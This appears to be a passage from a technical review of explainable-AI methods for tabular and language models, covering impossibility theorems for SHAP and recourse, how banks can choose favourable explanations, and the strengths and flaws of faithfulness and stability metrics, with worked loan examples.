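Recent evidence suggests that the accuracy lost by replacing an opaque model with a readable one depends on the data and on which readable model is chosen. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque models with a logistic regression, a decision tree and a new neural network designed to be readable. It reports macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and averages over the classes, with 1 as a perfect score. Across seven datasets, the better of the two traditional readable models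 trailed the best opaque model by 0.015 to 0.19. With the new network included among the readable models, the largest gap was 0.064, and on one dataset the network scored very slightly higher than the best opaque model. These scores do not measure whether a loan applicant could understand the network.

Generalised additive models are easier to read because they give each feature its own curve and add up the results. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they lose accuracy when complicated interactions dominate the data, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. Boosted trees generally beat neural networks on such data, though, so an additive model that matches a neural network may still fall short of the best opaque model. In the loan example the loss would be small. If the output changes evenly between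 the four points in the original table of queries, an additive model could stay within 0.025 of the bank's model throughout that range.

A bank may have to try several readable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen kinds on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best when the task was to predict a number. On classification tasks, which include loan decisions, the models had no such predictable ranking. Models explicitly designed to have a very short structure took much longer to train.

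All this is a good reason for a bank to try a readable model first. But it doesn't show that an equally accurate readable model always exists, and it doesn't help an applicant whose bank has already chosen an opaque one.

### Which falsehoods matter

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that explanations of opaque models contain falsehoods but denies that this is enough to reject them. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature, so it helps to leave them out. In contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. That simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped it. For Sullivan, a false simplification (an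 "idealisation") succeeds if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

One way to test an attribution by this standard is to remove every feature it marks as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that did this for LIME or SHAP, although the comparison between LENS and SHAP, in which SHAP did worse, comes close. Sullivan also cites an experiment in which the best attribution method agreed with the opaque model only about 85% of the time, and concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort things that matter.

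Whether a counterfactual succeeds depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to understand the model can ignore links between features if the model ignores them too. Those links matter to someone who wants recourse, because changing one feature may change another. Advice limited to changeable features can also hide the main reason for a decision, if that reason was the applicant's sex or race. Sullivan therefore suggests evaluating recourse by whether people can act on it, and telling them that it doesn't explain the decision.

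Sullivan considers using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. But nobody has a rule for weighing these methods when they conflict, and several explanations at once may confuse people. Sullivan doubts the approach would be useful outside technical audits. Some hybrid methods do have a rule for conflicts. CLEAR checks its equation against counterfactuals found by querying the model, so if the two conflict, the equation is wrong.

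### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are useful to a developer debugging a model, who wants the most revealing explanation available, but useless or harmful when a bank explains why it refused a loan, because the bank may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest. Researchers have repeatedly shown that explanations can be manipulated, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because ordinary, defensible choices give the bank enough freedom to produce the explanation it prefers.

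The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the data it compares the applicant with, and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues give examples of how much these choices can matter:

- On the German Credit data, an ordinary opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.
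- On the same dataset, the SHAP scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels.
- In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, comparing someone with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the SHAP credit from one feature to another.

A bank that didn't want to discuss the applicant's debts could choose a comparison in which the debts score zero, and every number in the refusal letter would still be correct. Bordt and colleagues point out that human explanations build trust partly because the person giving them expects further questions and loses credibility if an explanation turns out to be false. A refusal letter is usually a single exchange, so the bank has little reason to expect such questions.

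An outside examiner could help, but would need to query the model even to check that the explanations are related to its decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data. Access to the code and training data would let the examiner detect careless work, but not show that a reasonable choice of explanation method was wrong, because there is no single correct explanation to compare its output with.

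This is a strong argument against letting the bank choose its own attributions, and combining methods doesn't answer it. With CF-SHAP, for instance, the bank would choose the counterfactuals instead of the background dataset. But Bordt and colleagues go too far when they say that explanations are useless to anyone who can query the model. They accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and one such test is using GLOBE-CE to compare how much men and women would have to change to be approved. Counterfactuals also give the applicant some protection that attributions don't. An applicant who returns with an income of £39,000 and nothing else changed can expect a loan, and a refusal would show that the explanation was false or that the bank had changed its model.

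### What SHAP scores can't show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no attribution method satisfying both completeness and linearity can reliably show how a small change in one feature affects a model's output.

- *Complete*: the scores add up to the gap from the average background output (local accuracy), $\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$, where $\mu$ is the background.
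- *Linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires two conditions. First, the feature must be continuous, and the background must include values of it outside the small range in question. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in either of the ways being compared within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

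Suppose the loan applicant asks whether a raise of £2,000 would help, and the background is one customer who earns £45,000 and has the same debts. Here are two models the bank might be using, with the output changing evenly between the incomes shown:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £32,000 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| £39,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| £45,000 (the background customer) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

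Income scores −0.50 in both models because only the first and last rows affect the score. Yet the raise helps in model A and hurts in model B. Changing the output at £45,000 could also give income any other score without changing what a small raise does. If model B's output there were 0.20, income would score zero even though the model still responds to income.

The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour within the small range and any score, some model in the class has both. Now suppose that someone uses the scores to decide whether a small increase would help, perhaps with the aid of a coin. Let $p$ be their lowest probability of being right for any model in which it helps, and $q$ the lowest for any model in which it doesn't. The theorem implies that

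$$p+q\le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the scores already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in a rich class. SHAP may still work well for a particular model, so it is too strong to summarise the theorem as "SHAP is no better than guessing", as people sometimes do. For example, if the reader knows that the model is linear, the scores reveal its weights. But attributions can mislead even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of backgrounds, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ was the opposite of the slope in 25–50% of cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different proof that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions if some features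 are correlated, and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradient methods did much better on some tabular tasks but not on images.

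The recourse experiments are less convincing than the theorem. They used a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule fails even for a linear model, where a feature that raises the output gets a negative SHAP score whenever its value is below average. A reader who knew the average could correct for this. The same problem probably explains why Integrated Gradients did better when the comparison case had the lowest value of every feature, since no value could then be below the comparison value. The experiments therefore mainly show that a common way of reading the scores doesn't work. The theorem, by contrast, holds however the reader uses the scores, even if the reader knows the background.

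Their own recommendation is to define the question precisely and then query the model. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a range $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values of it. If the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, this test never gives a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

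If the fraction is 0.1, then 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In an example with ten features, it takes about 20,000.

### Advice that works or advice that changes smoothly

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved a separate result about advice. They treat an attribution as a vector, where a positive score means "raise this feature" and a negative score means "lower it". The difference between a counterfactual and the original input is also a vector. They define two properties that one might want these vectors to have.

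- *Recourse sensitivity*: if a person can get a satisfactory result by changing their input by at most a distance $\delta$, the arrow points towards a change that works. Formally, $\varphi_f(x)=\alpha(y-x)$ for some $\alpha>0$ and some $y$ that is both within reach and satisfactory.
- *Robustness*: the arrow changes continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations.

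The first property is a weak requirement, because the arrow can have any length and point towards any change that achieves the goal. Even so, for almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

A model with one feature $x$ and output $x^2$ shows why. Suppose people want to raise the output by 3 and can move $x$ by at most 2. Anyone with $x$ above 0.25 can succeed only by moving right, and anyone below −0.25 only by moving left. The arrow must therefore be positive above 0.25 and negative below −0.25. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between can succeed by moving in either direction, so an arrow of zero wrongly indicates that no move would work.

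SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over nearby points, gives $2x$ in this example. This changes smoothly but is zero at $x=0$, so it gives no direction there. The nearest counterfactual works for everyone, but its direction flips at $x=0$. Fokkema and colleagues found a similar failure with a simple program that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected portrait, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave flat maps that showed no useful change, even though darkening the background would have worked.

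Both properties are possible, however, for linear models and for any other model whose acceptance region is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two accepted cases is also accepted. Each input then has exactly one nearest accepted point, which moves gradually as the input changes. Few opaque models are likely to meet this condition, since even adding a squared feature to a linear model can break it. Inputs with two equally near accepted points may be rare, but many people could still have data close to such an input.

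The theorem is a weaker objection to counterfactuals than to smooth attributions. Two nearly identical applicants may get opposite counterfactual advice, one to close credit accounts and the other to open more. This may look arbitrary, and it may be unfair if one change is much harder, but the advice works for both of them. With a smooth attribution, some applicant must get advice that doesn't work, even though good advice exists. Fokkema and colleagues agree that recourse should come first when it conflicts with smoothness.

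### Which combined methods escape

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't strictly cover CF-SHAP, because the theorem assumes a background that doesn't depend on the model, but the underlying problem remains. In both model A and model B, the nearest income that gets the loan is £39,000. With that single counterfactual as the background, income scores −0.30 in both models, and the score still doesn't show whether a raise of £2,000 would help. It does correctly show that a raise to £39,000 would add 0.30, but only because nothing else differs between the applicant and the counterfactual.

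Sets of counterfactuals, rules and equations aren't complete and linear attributions, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a broader result that covers some of them. They start with all the models a person considers possible and remove those that don't fit the prediction and its explanation. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of inputs, the remaining models allow fewer combinations of predictions than the models that fit the prediction alone. By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores and Anchors rules are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Giving a finite number of explanations instead of one doesn't change these results.

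For example, an applicant who learns that the model accepts an income of £39,000 can't be sure it accepts £39,500, because the output could drop between the two. A counterfactual known to be the closest would at least rule out acceptance anywhere nearer, but practical search methods don't guarantee finding the closest one. Similarly, a rule that holds for 90% of the people in a region doesn't show who the other 10% are. This affects T-CREx, whose rules often failed for people who moved just inside a region. CLEAR measures its boundary points, but its equation only estimates the model's output between them.

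The result changes if the reader knows of limits on the model. Suppose the bank guarantees that £1,000 of income never changes the output by more than 0.05. If the model gives 0.60 at £42,000, every income from £40,000 to £44,000 must get the loan if the debts stay the same. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are informative for models with such a limit, and that SHAP scores and Anchors rules are informative for shallow decision trees. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof of their theorem about SHAP still works when the model's rate of change is limited. A guarantee that more income never lowers the output would help with the applicant's question, because it would rule out model B.

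Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. This supports Rudin less than it seems to, because a model can be simple in this sense without being readable. A neural network whose output changes slowly may still have far too many weights for a person to follow. A bank could use such a network, publish the limit on its rate of change, and give applicants counterfactuals that allow some conclusions about nearby cases.

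The theorem about recourse divides the methods differently, according to whether they give each person one piece of advice or several:

| Method | What it gives each person | Consequence when two opposite changes would work |
|---|---|---|
| CF-SHAP | one score and direction per feature | the directions can cancel out, leaving no advice |
| GLOBE-CE with one direction | the same direction as everyone else | some people may get a direction that never works |
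| T-CREx | one region to move into | the advice can switch abruptly between similar people |
| DiCE and LORE | several counterfactuals or rules | both changes can appear, if the search finds them |
| CLEAR | an equation and boundary values | a squared term can represent both changes |

Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people every option that would work, because the full set can change gradually even when the best option switches. They offer this as a preliminary idea and don't prove that any existing method achieves it. DiCE, for example, may miss some options. Still, a method that shows several checked options avoids the worst outcome, telling people that nothing would help when something would.

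### When the bank changes its model

A counterfactual describes the current model, but an applicant may need a year to make the suggested change, and the bank may have retrained the model by then. An income of £39,000 is only just enough to get the loan, so it would not be enough under even a slightly stricter model.

Counterfactuals that work for one type of model can fail for another. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, ran a larger test with seven types of model trained on the same data. They expected counterfactuals to fail most often in areas with few real cases, because there is little data there to make the models agree.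 Their method, DensityFlow, learns to distinguish real data from random noise and steers counterfactuals towards areas with many real cases of the desired class.

They compared it with four other methods, all of which aim for robust counterfactuals. The percentages are the average share of the seven models that gave the wanted result:

| Dataset | DensityFlow | DensityFlow without adjusting to the seven models | Best other method |
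|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 90% | 77% | 75% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 73% | 70% | 61% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Blood | 66% | 53% | 51% |

The middle column is the most relevant to retraining. The full version of DensityFlow queries the seven models while it learns, and a bank can't query next year's model. Without those queries, between about a quarter and a half of the results failed. Retraining the same type of model on slightly newer data would probably cause fewer failures than switching between seven types, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this, or what happens when the data themselves change, for instance in a recession.

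Removing the part of DensityFlow that favours well-populated areas of the data lowered its success rate on all four datasets, including from 66% to 50% on the Blood data. This suggests that some combined methods will be more robust than others. CF-SHAP's usual counterfactuals are real cases, which are more likely to lie in well-populated areas. COLA removes changes that are unnecessary under the current model, so its shortened counterfactuals may be more fragile. Neither paper tested this. Tan and colleagues also warn that some legitimate cases are rare and that historical data may contain few people from some groups, so advice that favours well-populated areas may serve those groups badly.

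Applicants can protect themselves against retraining by going further than the counterfactual requires, but that makes the advice harder to follow. An interpretable model wouldn't solve the problem, because a bank can retrain that too. A bank could instead promise to judge anyone who follows its advice within a year by the model that produced the advice.

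## How explanations are scored and what the comparisons show

CLEAR, CF-SHAP and LENS all beat their rivals in tests, but each on a measure its own developers had devised. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that papers on new counterfactual methods generally show an advantage on selected measures, and that the field has no unified framework for evaluation. Stefanowski also cites a review of 381 papers on explanation, of which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in depth.

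Whether the hybrid methods count as an improvement depends on what the measures can detect. Most measures assess how closely an explanation matches what the model does, which is called fidelity (or "faithfulness" in many papers).

### Surrogate fit

For a surrogate, the simplest measure is how often it agrees with the opaque model:

$$\text{fit}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[g(z_i)=f(z_i)\bigr]$$

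Here $g$ is the surrogate's predicted class, $f$ is the model's, and the $z_i$ are $n$ inputs, usually generated near the case being explained. If the output is a number, researchers use the squared error or the share of variation explained.

CLEAR's developers found that a good average fit can hide large errors at the decision boundary. A surrogate can also match the model's predictions while relying on different features. If high earners in the test data nearly always have low debts, a surrogate that uses only debts may closely match a model that uses only income. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti, one of LORE's developers, which showed that high fit can be misleading. In these experiments, rule-based explainers missed some of the features in the true rules as the number of features grew, and attribution methods overlooked relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

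### Deletion and insertion

An attribution doesn't predict the model's output, so researchers usually test its ranking of the features. The deletion test works like this:

1. Replace the value of the highest-ranked feature with a neutral one, and record the model's support for its original prediction.
2. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, until no original values remain.
3. Average the recorded numbers. A low average is good, because support should fall early if the top features are the ones the model relies on.

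The insertion test starts from neutral values and restores the original ones, again from the top of the ranking, so a high average is good. If $s$ is the model's support and $T_i$ contains the top $i$ of $d$ features, the two averages are

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}s(x\text{ without }T_i),\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}s(\text{only }T_i\text{ from }x)$$

For the refused loan applicant, the support for refusal is one minus the model's output, or 0.80. The neutral values here are those of the customer who earns £45,000 and owes £4,000. Replacing income first lowers the support to 0.30, and then replacing debts lowers it to 0.20, for an average of 0.25. Replacing debts first lowers it to 0.60, and then replacing income lowers it to 0.20, for an average of 0.40. A ranking with income on top therefore scores better on the test, because its average is lower.

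The insertion score can favor explanations that mark more of the input as important. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves this for video-classifier explanations that mark each part of a video as either important or unimportant. If two such explanations meet certain conditions and rank the parts in the same order, the one that marks more of the video as important gets the higher insertion score. The deletion score doesn't have this bias.

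Developers can also train a method to do well on the test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a neural network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings with high insertion scores. Across four image classifiers, its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.455 for the next-best method, which they ran on only three of the classifiers. Ra-NEM ranked fifth on one classifier. It also did well on measures it wasn't trained on, so its rankings probably reflect something real about the models. But training it for high insertion scores gives it an advantage on this test over methods that weren't trained that way.

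### Why perturbation tests can mislead

Deletion and insertion are perturbation tests, which alter an input and observe the output. Support for the prediction may fall because the model relied on the deleted feature, or because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Such inputs include a photograph with a black rectangle in it, for most image classifiers, and a 29-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job, for a loan model.

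The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose the loan applicant and the model stay the same, but the neutral values come from someone who earns £32,000 and owes £4,000. Replacing income first now gives an average of 0.64, and replacing debts first gives 0.57, so a ranking with debts on top scores better on the test.

Møller and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters for three methods on one image classifier. Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with a blurred version of the image. The three methods ranked in the same order with zeros, blur and random noise. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ra-NEM had been trained with all three replacements, and the gaps between the methods were large enough that their order was unlikely to change.

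A test can also favour a method that uses the same replacement values as the test. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images to avoid favouring Integrated Gradients, which usually measures from a black image. Tests of the hybrid methods need similar care, because a deletion test that filled in values from nearby accepted customers would favour CF-SHAP, which computes its scores from those same customers.

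One remedy is to retrain the model. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test input, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{drop}(t)=\text{accuracy}(f)-\text{accuracy}(f_t)$$

where $f_t$ is the model trained without the top share $t$ of the features. The altered inputs are no longer strange to the new model, but the new model isn't the one that refused the loan. If the data include both salary and income tax paid, the bank's model may rely entirely on salary, yet a model retrained without salary could use the tax figure and lose almost no accuracy. ROAR would then wrongly suggest that salary was unimportant.

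Deletion can also leak information. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), work on a later method called ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. If the top-ranked pixels in a picture of a dog trace its outline, deleting them leaves a dog-shaped hole. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values and doesn't retrain the model.

### Changing values instead of deleting them

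Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, raise a further objection to deletion. Suppose two reviews are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad", and a classifier rates the first positive and the second negative. An explanation that names the last word is correct for both. But deleting that word leaves two identical texts, which the classifier must rate either positive or negative. One review therefore keeps its original rating, and the test fails its explanation even though it is correct.

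They propose to score an attribution with counterfactuals:

1. Take the features that the explanation names, and keep everything else fixed.
2. Search for new values of those features that change the predicted class. For categories, try every combination. For words, search for the smallest sufficient change in the numbers that represent them.
3. Divide the share of cases in which the search succeeds by the average size of the change:

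$$C=\frac{\text{validity}}{\text{proximity}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\neq \hat y_i^{\,\text{cf}}]}{\sum_i \text{dist}(x_i,x_i^{\,\text{cf}})}$$

To check the score, they explained logistic regressions, whose important features can be read from the model. They ranked six sources of explanations, including LIME, Anchors and random choice, by how many of the important features each found. Then they compared that ranking with the rankings from $C$ and from two deletion-based measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On the Adult income data, the rank correlation was 1.00 for $C$ and 0.73 for both deletion-based measures. On film reviews, it was 0.87 for $C$, 0.73 for comprehensiveness and 0.60 for sufficiency.

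The advantage is smaller than it looks. Six methods form only 15 pairs, so 0.73 means two pairs are in the wrong order and 0.87 means one is. On the Adult data, Ge and colleagues coded the categories in a way that gave every change in the exhaustive search the same distance, so validity alone determined that ranking. A feature with many possible values also gives the search more chances to succeed. Logistic regression is an easy case because it has no interactions in the relevant sense.

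Replacing "good" with "bad" is a more sensible test than removing the word, but the method can still produce unrealistic inputs because it changes the named features without adjusting the others.

### Fidelity tests that contradict each other

Even a well-run test measures only one kind of fidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of the following measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

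- *Comprehensiveness* is the loss of support when the named features $R$ are removed, $s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R)$. Higher is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the loss of support when only the named features are kept, $s(x)-s(\text{only }R)$. Lower is better.
- *Infidelity* is the average squared error when the attribution scores $\phi$ are used to predict the effect of a change $I$, or $\mathbb{E}_I\bigl[(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)])^2\bigr]$. Lower is better.

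Suppose a model's support is $0.6\max(x_1,x_2)+0.3x_3$, all three features are 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The support starts at 0.9. One explanation consists of $x_1$ and another of $x_3$. Removing $x_1$ changes nothing, because $x_2$ keeps the maximum at 1, while removing $x_3$ lowers the support by 0.3, so $x_3$ scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves a support of 0.6 and keeping only $x_3$ leaves 0.3, so $x_1$ scores better on sufficiency.

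Infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on how many features the test removes at a time. The Shapley scores for this model are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). If the test removes one feature at a time, the Shapley scores have an error of 0.06 and the scores (0, 0, 0.3) have no error. If it removes two at a time, the Shapley scores still have an error of 0.06, but the other scores have an error of 0.12.

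Some tests are also trivial for certain methods. Sarpong and Commey note that one fidelity measure checks only whether the scores add up to the change in output, which SHAP scores do by construction.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" does not specify enough. If an explanation of a refusal names income, it could mean that the refusal depended on income or that income was enough to produce it. Evaluators have to decide which meaning applies before choosing a test. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight existing measures in a common form and show that they differ in which inputs they compare, which responses they count as favourable and how they combine the results.

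This is convincing for attributions, and it fits the case for reporting necessity and sufficiency separately. But a bank could choose the claim on which its explanations score best, much as it can choose a background dataset. The claim therefore needs to be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

### Stability

Stability measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly:

$$\text{sensitivity}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert\phi(x+\epsilon)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

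where $\epsilon$ is a small random change. In the tests by Møller and colleagues, average sensitivity ranged from 0.152 for Ra-NEM to 1.350 for a gradient-based version of SHAP.

Low sensitivity isn't always good, because an explanation that never changes would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, give the example of two inputs that differ only in the feature at the root of a decision tree. The model applies different logic to each input because they follow different branches, so correct explanations should differ sharply.

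Møller and colleagues partly guard against this by scrambling the model's weights and computing the attributions again. If the new rankings resemble the old ones, the explanation doesn't depend much on what the model learned. Ra-NEM passed this test, with a correlation of 0.051 between its original rankings and those for the scrambled models.

### Counterfactual-ability

The tests of CF-SHAP used counterfactual-ability, which rates an explanation by how easily a person who follows it can reverse a decision. Albini and colleagues (2022) define it as the negative of the lowest cost of doing so:

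$$\text{CF}(x,\phi,\tau)=-\min_{x'\in A(x,\phi,\tau),\ F(x')\neq F(x)}c(x,x')$$

Here $F$ is the model's decision, $c$ is the cost of a change, measured in percentiles, and $A$ is the set of changes the person would consider after seeing the scores $\phi$ and directions $\tau$. In the experiments, $A$ is a straight line because the simulated person divides effort among the top features in fixed proportions.

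Suppose the applicant's income of £30,000 is at the 30th percentile and £39,000 is at the 50th. An explanation that includes only income then scores −0.20. If an explanation includes only debts, and no reduction in debts would be enough for a loan, it scores minus infinity. A single such case would make the average score minus infinity, so Albini and colleagues report how often CF-SHAP scores higher, not by how much.

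Counterfactual-ability rests on assumptions about behaviour that nobody has checked with real applicants, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that people's reactions are hard to predict. The measure can rank attributions as advice, but it can't show that an attribution is worth having. Albini and colleagues point out that if the person considers every possible change, the best result is the counterfactual that requires the least change. An applicant who receives that counterfactual directly will therefore do at least as well as one who receives any attribution.

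### Conflicting standards for counterfactuals

The usual properties of a good counterfactual can pull in different directions. Three options for the loan applicant show how, with distance measured relative to each feature's ordinary spread:

| Counterfactual | Distance | Features changed | Model's output | Matches a real customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earn £39,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | no |
| earn £36,000 and owe £6,000 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.52 | no |
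| earn £45,000 and owe £4,000 | 4.33 | 2 | 0.80 | yes |

The pay rise is the closest option and changes the fewest features, but it only just reaches the threshold. The last option is the safest and most plausible, but it is also the hardest to achieve.

Stefanowski reports that no method is best on all such measures, and that even similar methods produce quite different counterfactuals. Stefanowski's group therefore generates candidates with several methods and discards any that is worse than another on one criterion and no better on the rest. If many remain, the group picks the candidate closest to an imaginary one with the best value on every criterion.

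In the loan example, the discarding step removes nothing, because each option beats each of the others on at least one criterion. If each criterion is scaled from 0 to 1, the ideal-point step chooses the £39,000 option when it uses distance, features changed and output. Adding the last column produces a tie between that option and the real customer. The procedure makes the trade-off explicit, but the result still depends on which criteria someone chose to include.

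### Tests with known answers

A stronger test uses a case where the correct explanation is known in advance. Ge and colleagues used logistic regressions, and the CounterShapley paper used a small decision tree.

Scoring methods can also be tested on cases where the right answer is known. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) does this for circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task. It swaps some components of a reference circuit for others and checks whether the reference still gets the better fidelity score. On one task, with half of the components swapped and the inactive parts set to zero, the score was wrong in 26 of 30 comparisons. On another task, it was wrong in 23 of 30 comparisons after a single swap, but in none after three-quarters of the components were swapped. Circuits aren't feature scores, but the fidelity test has the same basic form as deletion.

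*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations that highlight the words behind a language model's answer, using cases where the correct explanation is known. In one version, the model receives a question and a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, a passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that word. Other versions use an irrelevant passage or two passages with different answers.

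They tested four methods on four datasets and five models with up to 7 billion parameters:

- *Feature ablation* removes each word in turn.
- *Integrated Gradients* measures from a blank input.
- *Attention* uses the weights with which the model's last layer draws on each word.
- *MechLight*, their own method, finds the part of the model that most favours the given answer over the alternative, and reports its attention weights.

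All four methods performed poorly on long passages. On the dataset with the longest passages, none reliably ranked the answer among the top ten words. When there were two long passages, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, regardless of which passage the model had used.

With a single contradictory passage, MechLight and Integrated Gradients typically ranked the answer about third. But Integrated Gradients and attention barely helped to tell whether the model had used the passage or its memory, removing only about 9% of the uncertainty. Feature ablation removed about 20% and MechLight about 17%. Sun and colleagues found the poor results for Integrated Gradients and attention surprising because both had scored well on ordinary fidelity tests.

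MechLight did best overall, though its design may have helped. It selects the relevant part of the model differently depending on whether the answer comes from the passage or from memory, so it starts with some of the information it is tested on. The models are also small by current standards, and the answers are short and come from a single source. A summary of several documents would be harder to score this way.

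### Evidence from language models

Very little of the evidence for hybrid methods concerns language models. LIME-C and SHAP-C work on text, and LENS has explained a film-review classifier, but the main comparisons used tabular data. Recent research on language models tends to study attributions and counterfactuals separately.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to 116 features inside a language model and checks the scores by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and observing the effect. SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, but there was no significant correlation for the direction of the effects. CF-SHAP adds directions and is meant to solve the same problem with loan data, but the study didn't test a hybrid method.

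*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines counterfactuals that language models write to explain their own classifications. It scores them on whether the classification changes, how much of the original text is kept, and what share of the edits falls on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. The last measure rewards agreement with people, so a model that relies on an irrelevant word would score lower for correctly editing that word.

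### Whether a claim holds beyond a few examples

People often look at a few local explanations and draw a general conclusion about the model. Zhou and colleagues developed ExSum (short for "explanation summary") to test such conclusions. The user writes a rule with two parts, a condition $a$ that selects some words and a range $b$ in which their attribution scores should fall. Three measures then describe the rule:

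$$\text{coverage}=P\bigl(a(u)=1\bigr),\qquad \text{validity}=P\bigl(e(u)\in b(u)\mid a(u)=1\bigr)$$

$$\text{sharpness}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-P_E\bigl(b(u)\setminus\{e(u)\}\bigr)\mid a(u)=1\bigr]$$

Here $u$ is a word in a particular text, $e(u)$ is its score, and $P_E$ is the distribution of scores over all words. Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies, and validity is how often the rule is right. Sharpness is high if the range is narrow enough that a random word's score would rarely fall inside it.

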